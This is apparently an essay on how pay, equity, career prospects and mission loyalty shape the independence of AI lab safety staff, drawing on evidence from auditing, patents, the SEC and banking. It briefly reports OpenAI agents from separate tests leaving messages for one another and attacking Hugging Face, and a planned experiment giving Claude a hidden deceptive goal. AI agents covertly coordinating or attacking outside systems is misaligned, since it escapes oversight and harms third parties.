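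Better job offers explain the departures less well. Rivals were competing hard for AI researchers, and both Leike and Sutskever had new ventures within weeks. But a researcher who only wanted a better job had no need to attack his old employer as he left, and Kokotajlo left after refusing to sign an exit agreement, even though refusing put most of his family's wealth at risk. The explanation fits Schulman best. He moved to a competitor to do more hands-on research and said explicitly that a lack of support for alignment work was not the reason.

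Schulman's praise for OpenAI carries more weight than Sutskever's. When Sutskever said in May that he was confident in the company, its exit papers still forbade departing staff to criticise it. By August OpenAI had dropped those terms, so Schulman could have complained without risking his vested equity. He had also taken charge of the company's alignment research after Leike left, so at least one senior person who knew the work well was satisfied with the support it received. But he had been at OpenAI since its founding and may have wanted to part on good terms.

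On this evidence, commercial pressure explains a substantial part of Leike's decision to leave, and the events of November 2023 explain most of Sutskever's. Saunders and Kokotajlo spoke mainly of lost trust, which could have come from either the commercial pressure or those events. None of this establishes that OpenAI's leaders set out to weaken the team. They may have given it whatever chips were left after other needs each quarter. In either case, after Sutskever, his co-leader, lost his seat on the board, Leike could not appeal to anyone with the power to give him the chips.

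### The Safety and Security Committee

Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on important safety decisions. Altman led it with three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired the board. The chief executive was therefore helping to oversee the company's safety work just after a senior safety researcher had resigned over his leadership. Five of the company's technical and policy experts also sat on the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024, when Altman was still a member.

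Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, and the other member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise the safety evaluations of new models and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Before that, it could only make recommendations.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee remained part of the nonprofit, which controls the company and was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter now sits only on the Foundation's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, he can attend the company board's meetings and see the safety information it receives, but can't vote. The committee's other three members served on both boards, according to Fortune (2025).

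Kolter is less dependent on OpenAI than any of its employees, because he has a university post to return to. He still has a tie to the company, because he co-founded Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for weaknesses and tested an OpenAI model in early 2025. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had resisted. OpenAI's safety staff therefore have at least one way to get a release delayed over a concern, through a committee whose chair doesn't risk a promotion by acting on it.

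But the overlap between the boards brings back some of the pressure. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by campaigners for stricter oversight of OpenAI, found that most of the directors had business ties to the company or interests elsewhere in the AI industry. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026 and each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The company's charter requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. This legal duty is useful, but a director can still notice that a delay would upset a supplier his own company relies on.

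In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation described him as a non-voting observer there. His appointment appears to satisfy OpenAI's commitment to a second director who serves only the nonprofit. If the committee's other members have not changed, three of its five members still sit on both boards.

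Christiano seems willing to disagree with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. The Foundation's announcement did not mention his pay or whether he holds shares in the company, which would help outsiders judge how independent he is.

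The committee relies on employees for its information, however independent its members are. Its members all work part-time, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, people at OpenAI noticed agents from separate tests leaving messages for one another but did not understand what this meant. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee. An employee who wanted to tell it might have had to contradict a superior who had decided that the matter was not serious.

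### Who appoints, pays and removes safety staff today

OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen announced the arrangement when OpenAI merged safety and research in July 2026. He told staff that safety work had become harder to coordinate because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often. He also said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

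That may be true, and Leike had complained of having too little say in the company's work. But Chen is responsible both for producing new models and for making sure they are safe. If Glaese thinks a model needs another month of testing, she must persuade Chen, who will also have to explain the delay to Altman.

Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor to Johannes Heidecke, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. If an interim head wants to keep the job, each objection she raises may affect whether she gets it. A separate head of preparedness, who deals with catastrophic risks, remained in post. An earlier head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on an OpenAI healthcare team. Obsolete reported that the change became public only weeks later, when he announced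 it on LinkedIn. He presented it as a return to hands-on work, and there is no sign that anyone pushed him out.

Several other senior people working on safety or ethics left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. Their reasons probably differed. But Sutskever's team had depended on his standing within the company, and a newcomer needs time to build that kind of influence.

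OpenAI pays all of these people, and its management can move or dismiss them. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, so it could in principle remove a board that tolerated retaliation against safety staff. But Altman is also a director of the Foundation. OpenAI agreed to have a compensation committee of independent directors only, but the campaigners found no public confirmation that one exists. Such committees usually set the pay of top executives, so even a diligent one might never review the pay of someone two levels below Chen.

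At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, depends less on Dario Amodei than most subordinates do on their bosses. He is a co-founder with a stake about the size of Amodei's, so he hardly needs a salary, a reference or a promotion. But his independence comes from his wealth and history at the company, and an outsider who succeeded him might have neither. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy made the officer responsible for ensuring that the work the policy required had enough resources, which Leike could not do for his own team.

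Anthropic's safety researchers are more like ordinary employees. TechCrunch reported in May 2024 that Leike would answer to Kaplan when he joined the company. Kaplan therefore oversaw both Anthropic's scientific work and its new alignment team. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, and the board can replace Amodei. But the trust's published powers concern the board, and the company hires, pays and dismisses the people who run its safety tests.

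Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust. It belongs entirely to Google, which pays its staff. DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to negotiate a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In April 2025 DeepMind described two internal bodies that review its models for risks, both led by its own employees. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director, jointly chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

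A safety officer at Google DeepMind holds shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so delaying one AI model should affect the value of her shares less than it would at OpenAI or Anthropic. But she depends just as much on her superiors for compute, staff and promotion. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was stepping down, according to Fortune (2026). He had warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, and Google was free to replace him with someone who worried about them less.

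## Career prospects and loyalty in an industry with few employers

A safety officer who owns no shares in her company still has to think about her next job. If she works on the most advanced models, often called frontier models, perhaps half a dozen companies in the world could employ her to do the same work. These companies compete for customers and hire one another's staff.

Much of this work needs a model that only its developer can alter. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an experiment that Evan Hubinger was planning at Anthropic in 2023. He wanted to build a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then test whether standard training would remove the deception. For that he needed an employer that would let him retrain its model and pay for the chips. University researchers can run similar experiments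 on models that anyone may download, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one. If the officer with the four bad test runs left, she would therefore lose both her salary and her ability to investigate the problem that worried her.

A bad reputation also does more harm when there are few possible employers. Suppose four rival companies could employ a safety officer, and each would normally have a 40% chance of offering her a job. Her chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If a reputation for holding up launches cuts each company's chance of making an offer to 20%, her chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. An accountant with forty possible employers could suffer the same damage and still be almost certain of an offer. If work outside these companies would pay the officer $200,000 a year less, the 28-point fall costs her, on average,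 about $56,000 for every year she would have spent at a rival. The loss may be higher, because managers in a small field know one another and one bad reference could put off all four companies.

There is little public evidence about how often this happens. Six of the 13 people who signed the June 2024 open letter on the right to warn withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The other two had already left the company, which had just released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it. These two may have worried about future employers, but they could also have feared being left out of a share sale. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* quoted Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint that companies were making researchers afraid of retaliation when few other people could warn the public.

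### Where departing safety staff went

The best-known people to leave since 2024 have had no obvious trouble finding something else to do.

| Who left | From | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic the same month |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines Lab |
| Pavel Izmailov | OpenAI, April 2024 | Worked at Anthropic and took a post at New York University |
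| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded an investment fund focused on AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies |
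| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic, early 2026 | Joined OpenAI as head of preparedness |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Left with no job arranged |

Staff have moved in both directions between Anthropic and OpenAI. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reported that Scandinaro had left Anthropic for OpenAI and that two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, had left to start something new.

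None of the nine went straight into government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research centre before becoming head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. His career suggests that someone can work outside the companies for years and still be welcome back. It also means that nonprofit researchers and government officials may want to protect their chances of a future role at an AI company.

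Kokotajlo and Brundage probably gained the most freedom to speak, since neither now needs an AI company's permission to publish an opinion. But they gave up routine access to unreleased models and internal test results.

These are also the people journalists followed. Leike ran a team and Sutskever had helped found the company, so rivals and investors already knew their work. A tester who left after a quarrel over one release, and whose best work was confidential, might have had a much harder time, and we probably wouldn't hear about it.

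### Whether rival employers make staff freer

An officer who knows that a competitor would hire her can risk annoying her superior. On this view, competition between AI companies protects safety staff, even though it also pressures companies to release models quickly. In the earlier example, if there were eight rivals instead of four, an officer with a damaged reputation would have about an 83% chance of getting an offer, up from 59%.

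Leike's move supports this view. He joined Anthropic within two weeks of saying publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Izmailov found work at Anthropic even though OpenAI had dismissed him over an alleged leak. At least for researchers this skilled, a dispute with one company did not prevent another from hiring them.

However, Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company, so it had a reason to welcome a critic of OpenAI. An officer who thinks every company should slow down is less attractive to a rival. A competitor that hired Jacob Coxon, for example, would be hiring someone who had publicly doubted whether it should continue its main business. The chance of moving to a rival therefore makes it safer for an officer to criticise one company than to criticise the race between them.

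A new job would also give the officer a new grant of unvested equity and a new superior, and therefore the same reasons to keep quiet about her new employer. Meanwhile, her old company could release the model without her. The option to leave helps safety most when it lets her stay and argue, because she cannot repeat the test after she leaves.

### What patent examiners and SEC lawyers do before changing jobs

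Economists have measured how the hope of a later job affects people who oversee companies. Two large American studies of the revolving door, the movement of staff between an overseeing body and the firms it oversees, reached nearly opposite results.

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Most inventors hire a law firm to write the application and argue with the examiner, and these firms also recruit examiners. After two years an examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney may start at up to $160,000. Letters between the examiner and the law firm name both, so each firm knows who refused its application.

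Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who judged them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners who moved to a law firm had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to that firm than to others. In the strictest comparison, which accounted for how generous each examiner and how successful each firm was in general, the gap was still about 8.5 percentage points, in a sample where examiners granted 63% of applications.

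Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them. Their grant rate was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, where they might plausibly have looked for work. This is hard to explain if examiners simply admired a firm's work, approved more of it and later chose to work there. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents on average, which suggests that the examiners had accepted weaker inventions. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires a secret deal, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern.

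The evidence from the SEC, the US securities regulator, points mostly the other way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. The study measured the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

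In cases with damages, the lawyers who later joined private firms had obtained larger sums than their colleagues, but they did no better or worse on the other two measures, parallel criminal cases and charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had won damages about 28% higher than those who joined a typical firm. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to run alongside a criminal case, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. Some results were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

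The study also covers only cases in which the SEC decided to sue, so a lawyer who quietly dropped an investigation to please a future employer would not appear in it. deHaan and colleagues tried to check for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to ignore, and found no sign of it. Michael Smallberg, of a watchdog group that had criticised the SEC's revolving door, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that any single study could track every effect. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on the SEC as inconclusive.

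The two results can both be right, because the future employers want different things. A patent law firm gains when an examiner approves its applications, so an examiner who wants a job there has a reason to be lenient with them. A firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how the SEC builds a strong case. A large penalty against another firm's client does not hurt the firm, and it demonstrates the skill of the SEC lawyer who won it. The penalty is also public, whereas hardly anyone notices a well-judged refusal of a patent.

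The studies also make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann mainly compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another. An SEC lawyer could be tougher than most of her colleagues and still go easier on a firm she hoped to join.

A safety officer who hopes to move to a rival is in some ways like the SEC lawyer. The rival loses nothing if she delays her employer's model, and may gain from it. If the rival wants people who are good at finding dangerous faults, she has a career reason to look hard for such faults. But most of her findings are confidential. A rival sees the research she publishes and hears what her former managers say about her, and they might describe a three-week delay as either thorough work or obstruction. The hope of a new job may therefore do more to improve her published research than to make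 her willing to block a release.

An outside evaluator who hopes to join the company whose model she is testing is much more like the patent examiner. A mild report helps the company she wants to work for, and its staff know who wrote it. If the patent results apply here, the danger is greatest when AI companies are hiring heavily. Moving safety tests to an independent organisation would end the company's control over the evaluator's current salary, but her hope of a job there could still influence her. An officer who wants a promotion at her own company faces a similar temptation.

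### Loyalty to the mission

Some people might go along with a risky release even if they didn't care about money or promotion, because they believe the world is safer if their company stays ahead.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers and later led a research infrastructure team. He resigned in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he believed the company had been founded on a sincere premise and attracted altruistic people. But if those people think Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they also have a strong altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

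He thinks this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress. Eventually, in his account, it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want while believing they are weighing the evidence fairly. Suppose the officer with the four bad runs owns no shares and thinks only about the public. She believes a three-week delay would add half a percentage point to the chance that a less careful rival builds the first extremely powerful system. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the rival gets there first and 10% if her own company does, so the delay adds 0.05 percentage points to the overall risk. If three weeks of tests would remove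 only 0.03 points, she should recommend the release. But if she put the rival's risk at 14%, the delay would add only 0.02 points, and she should recommend waiting.

These figures are invented, but they show that her opinion of a competitor can decide the matter even though it is unrelated to the test results. She probably formed that opinion among colleagues who share it. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which drew on Business Insider, reported a similar concern from Zarkesh: that Anthropic has an institutional incentive to take a pessimistic view of its rivals' intentions, especially those of Sam Altman and OpenAI, because distrust of them is a large part of its reason for pushing ahead. While he worked there, he described the company's culture as a "hive mind". According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he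 now considers his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical".

A former employee cited in The Week's *Anthropic* similarly said that many staff believe they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity and therefore think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power.

Loyal employees may be right about their rivals. OpenAI's old exit agreements gave people good reason to distrust it, and Zarkesh accepts that there is a history behind Anthropic's suspicion. His opinion changed after hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, many of whom have loyalties of their own. He worked in research and infrastructure, so he is a better witness to Anthropic's culture than to its safety assessments. Anthropic paused the release of new models four days after the date on his letter, which is evidence that the company would sometimes risk its lead.

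By early December, none of his former colleagues seems to have published a reply. Some had answered Coxon in September, without dismissing his fears. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Fortune (2026) reported. He said companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Hubinger said that he and others at Anthropic worried that AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

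Their jobs did not stop Marks and Hubinger from seeing the danger or describing it. But an employee can be frank about the general danger and still be biased about a particular release. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and that her work makes this slightly less likely, will find it very hard to resign or to weaken the company that makes the work possible.

The best argument for staying is that some safety research, such as Hubinger's deception experiment, requires access to advanced models. Critics reply that Anthropic's example encourages everyone else. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, relayed the commentator Liron Shapira's view that by building AI Anthropic "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who debated Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but said it would be better if nobody were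 moving towards superintelligence. Albergotti judged that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said about the risks, but motivated reasoning affects sincere people too.

Paying safety officers in cash would not reduce this bias, which may be strongest in people who would turn down equity on principle. The same loyalty can also lead someone to leave. Zarkesh left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, so his concern for the world became a reason to go.

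### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma was much closer to being a safety officer. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and had helped build and deploy defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. His last day was 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in wider society and in the company, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

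Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) took this to mean pressure on the safety team, but Sharma was writing about the whole organisation. He did not name a release that Anthropic should have delayed or a superior who had overruled him, and he praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. His letter is therefore good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt such pressure, partly from within himself, but it doesn't show whether the pressure changed any decision.

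Career ambition does not explain Sharma's resignation letter well. Landymore noted in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that public resignations can advertise the next start-up. But Sharma said he did not know what he would do next and hoped to study poetry. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reported that he was moving back to the UK, while others who had recently quit stayed in AI. He had no need to please a future employer in the industry or to attack its competitors.

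Even so, he could not say everything he wanted to. In a footnote he explained that he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which he would have liked to share but could not because of confidentiality agreements. One of them was about making the company more transparent and accountable to its own staff. PC Gamer called his letter one of the "wackiest" its readers would ever see. The details in those documents might have made people take it more seriously.

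## Evidence from other professions that check their paymasters

Mrinank Sharma did not say whether the pressure he felt had changed any decision at Anthropic. Economists and psychologists have looked for such changes in older professions. Auditors examine the accounts of the companies that pay them, risk officers limit the risks taken by the banks that employ them, and general counsel, the most senior lawyers inside companies, are supposed to keep their employers within the law. Many of them would sincerely deny that pay affects their conclusions, so researchers have had to test for an effect without relying on what they say.

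### Experiments on auditors' judgement

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. In one, a company had bought a loss-making American football team and wanted to record $212 million as goodwill, an asset it would not have to write down year by year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and the other half that they were working for an investor considering buying the company's shares.

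The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. When the auditors gave their own figures for the accounts, those imagining they worked for the company again favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

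The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had reason to try to be impartial. They had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after auditing the energy company Enron. The experiment also tested a simple safeguard by having some auditors work out their own figure before they saw the company's, but this made no measurable difference. A safety officer who writes down her interpretation of the four bad test runs before she hears the product team's explanation may therefore still favour her employer.

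Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of money from the effect of taking a side. The 112 participants, mostly young adults recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh, negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. The advisers first gave their clients advice, then privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if this private estimate came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. By then they had nothing to gain from favouring their clients, but the average estimate was $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers.

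Some advisers received a fixed $9, some received $3 plus a payment that rose with their client's gains, and some received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even advisers on a fixed fee were biased, which counts against the proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash. However, the study spread 56 advisers over six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a stake worth several years' salary.

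Pay did affect what the advisers told their clients. About half of those on a fixed fee or a share of the gains endorsed the client's valuation unchanged. Only 17% of those hoping for a later reward did so. The rest suggested changes, and two-thirds of their suggestions would have pushed the price further in the client's favour. They seem to have been trying to make themselves useful, much as patent examiners went easier on firms that might hire them. A safety officer who wants a promotion could similarly give the product team a better argument for release than the one it started with.

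In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed $9. The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $16.5 million and the buyers' advisers at $11.3 million. Advisers who chatted with their clients beforehand were no more biased than those who just sat next to them. Those who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference may have been due to chance.

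### Why people miss their own bias, and why disclosure may not help

Someone who has spent an hour arguing that a company is worth a lot will find the reasons for a high price easier to remember than the reasons for a low one. She may also change her private opinion to match what she said, to avoid thinking of herself as a hypocrite. Neither requires her to lie. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the result "moral seduction", in which conflicts of interest compromise professionals who often don't realise how compromised they are.

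The advisers in the experiments knew that their roles had affected them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' advisers thought that working for the buyer had lowered their private estimates by $130,000 on average, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were. Someone who conscientiously tries to correct for her bias will therefore correct for far too little of it.

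Moore and colleagues doubted that harsher penalties for fraud would make auditors objective, since people cannot decide to stop doing something they have not noticed. But nobody in their laboratory faced the risk of losing a licence or being sued. The researchers considered this perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results to working professionals, who may be more careful because of those risks. The advisers may also have given biased private estimates simply to look consistent with their earlier advice.

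Companies often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. According to Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, this is often ineffective because bad advice still influences people who have been told to distrust it. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar and earned more if the guesses were high. Advisers exaggerated more when the other person knew about this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

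Suppose the officer with the four bad runs reports a 1% chance of serious harm and adds that she owns $6 million of the company's shares. The board now knows her estimate may be too low, but it cannot tell whether she would have said 1.2% or 5% without the shares. Disclosure would help if it led the board to ask someone without shares to repeat the assessment.

### Stock options and whistleblowing

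Outside the laboratory, the stakes are real, but researchers can't assign people to different kinds of pay. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options held by ordinary employees at companies accused of publishing false accounts. False accounts usually overstate a company's performance, which keeps its share price up. An employee with options gains while the price stays up and may lose a lot by exposing the false accounts.

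The sample consisted of 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. Posner (2016) reported the main figures, which give the options granted to ordinary employees as a percentage of all the company's shares.

| Group of companies | Options granted |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the false accounts | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, until discovery | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
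| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies without a whistleblower | 2.44% |

Companies where no employee went to the authorities or the press granted 78% more options than companies where someone did. Their employees also held more options, equal to 6.14% of the shares compared with 3.47%. Call and colleagues concluded that companies give employees options partly to discourage whistleblowing.

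The figures better support a weaker conclusion, because misreporting companies granted far more options than the comparison companies even before their accounts went wrong. Buying silence therefore cannot explain the whole gap. A young company in a hurry to grow might both pay its staff in options and exaggerate its sales, and its employees might have believed in it too strongly to suspect anything. Richard Sloan, in his published discussion of the article, called its evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects", and the article acknowledged that employees' reasons for staying silent could not be observed. However, the sample leaves out any company that hid its false accounts successfully, so the study would underestimate the effect if options silenced people completely at some of those companies.

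*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that equity can encourage whistleblowing, because long-term shareholders benefit when someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) tested a version of this in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, an experiment that compared stock with and without selling restrictions. Managers were less willing to blow the whistle when they could sell freely. This makes sense, because a manager who must wait three years to sell probably can't get out before the fraud is exposed and the price collapses.

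But the managers only had to say what they would do. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2021) notes that restricted stock may encourage whistleblowing when large rewards are also available, but most safety officers cannot expect such rewards. It also reports that people at private companies are less likely to blow the whistle than people at listed ones. A safety officer may forfeit her unvested shares if the company dismisses her, so the restriction can also give her a reason to keep quiet.

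### Bank risk officers before the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer sets limits on what its traders and lenders may do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders often earned bonuses for taking the risks she was supposed to limit. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) asked whether banks with powerful risk officers took fewer risks. They scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on an index of risk controls. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if she was among its five best-paid executives, and if her pay was closer to the chief executive's. The index also included how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had worked in banking.

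Banks that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities that later collapsed and had a smaller proportion of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. The study also compared each bank with itself as its score changed between 2000 and 2008. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically varied), its tail risk fell by 0.62 standard deviations the following year. Tail risk means how badly the bank's shares did on the stock market's worst days. This is a large difference for a change in committees and pay. Ellul and Yerramilli extended the published version to cover 1995 to 2010 and again found that higher scores went with lower tail risk, as well as higher profits relative to the banks' assets.

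A cautious bank might appoint a strong risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, even if the officer had no effect on its lending. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in culture, and Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's earlier history to account for the possibility that its risk influenced its choice of controls. But a new chief executive who strengthened risk controls and cut dangerous lending at the same time could still produce the same pattern.

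These results also aren't evidence that cash is better than equity, because the index measured how much a risk officer earned relative to her boss, whatever form the pay took. They suggest that pay matters partly as a sign of rank. The paper cites work by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. Cutting a safety officer's pay to make her independent could therefore backfire if executives took her less seriously.

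Owning shares did not make bank leaders cautious either. Ellul and Yerramilli describe research by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, which found that banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives' incentives matched shareholders' interests more closely. But option pay did not make the banks' performance worse. These findings are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that options cause recklessness, and against the hope that executives with a lot to lose will avoid disaster.

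### General counsel and audit committees

The general counsel's position is perhaps the closest to that of a senior AI safety officer, because she is supposed to help the company succeed and also to stop it from doing certain things. *Executive Lawyers* (Morse, Wang and Wu, 2016) compared 536 companies that hired a general counsel as one of their five best-paid executives with 792 similar companies that did not. Hiring one was associated with about 50% fewer breaches of accounting and insider-trading rules, and 32% fewer of the other breaches that the paper grouped under monitoring, such as securities fraud. These lawyers seem to have reduced breaches even though the companies they checked paid them well.

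To estimate the effect of equity, Morse and colleagues took a sample of 414 hires and compared lawyers from law firms with lawyers from other companies. They assumed that recruits from law firms would at first respond less to equity because these recruits still saw themselves mainly as lawyers. They measured each lawyer's equity by its delta, which is usually the amount an executive gains when the share price rises by 1%. A delta about $22,000 above average was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a securities lawsuit. Hiring an executive lawyer normally reduced that chance by 1.7 points, so the extra equity cancelled most of the benefit.

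General counsels' equity had no detectable effect on breaches of accounting and insider-trading rules. They often have to sign off on compliance personally, and earlier research found that 93% of the people whom US authorities held responsible for false accounts had lost their jobs by the end of the case. Where general counsels had more choice about how closely to look, more equity was associated with worse results. The equity may have led them to spend more time on new business and less on checking, without their ignoring anything they found. An AI safety team that works on products as well as tests could face the same problem.

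The result depends on the assumption about law-firm recruits, which nobody can test directly. The result would be misleading if companies that recruited from other companies also differed in how equity affected their staff. The result for monitoring held up when the study controlled for the chief executive's equity, but the effect on general lawsuits was no longer statistically significant in the strictest version of the analysis.

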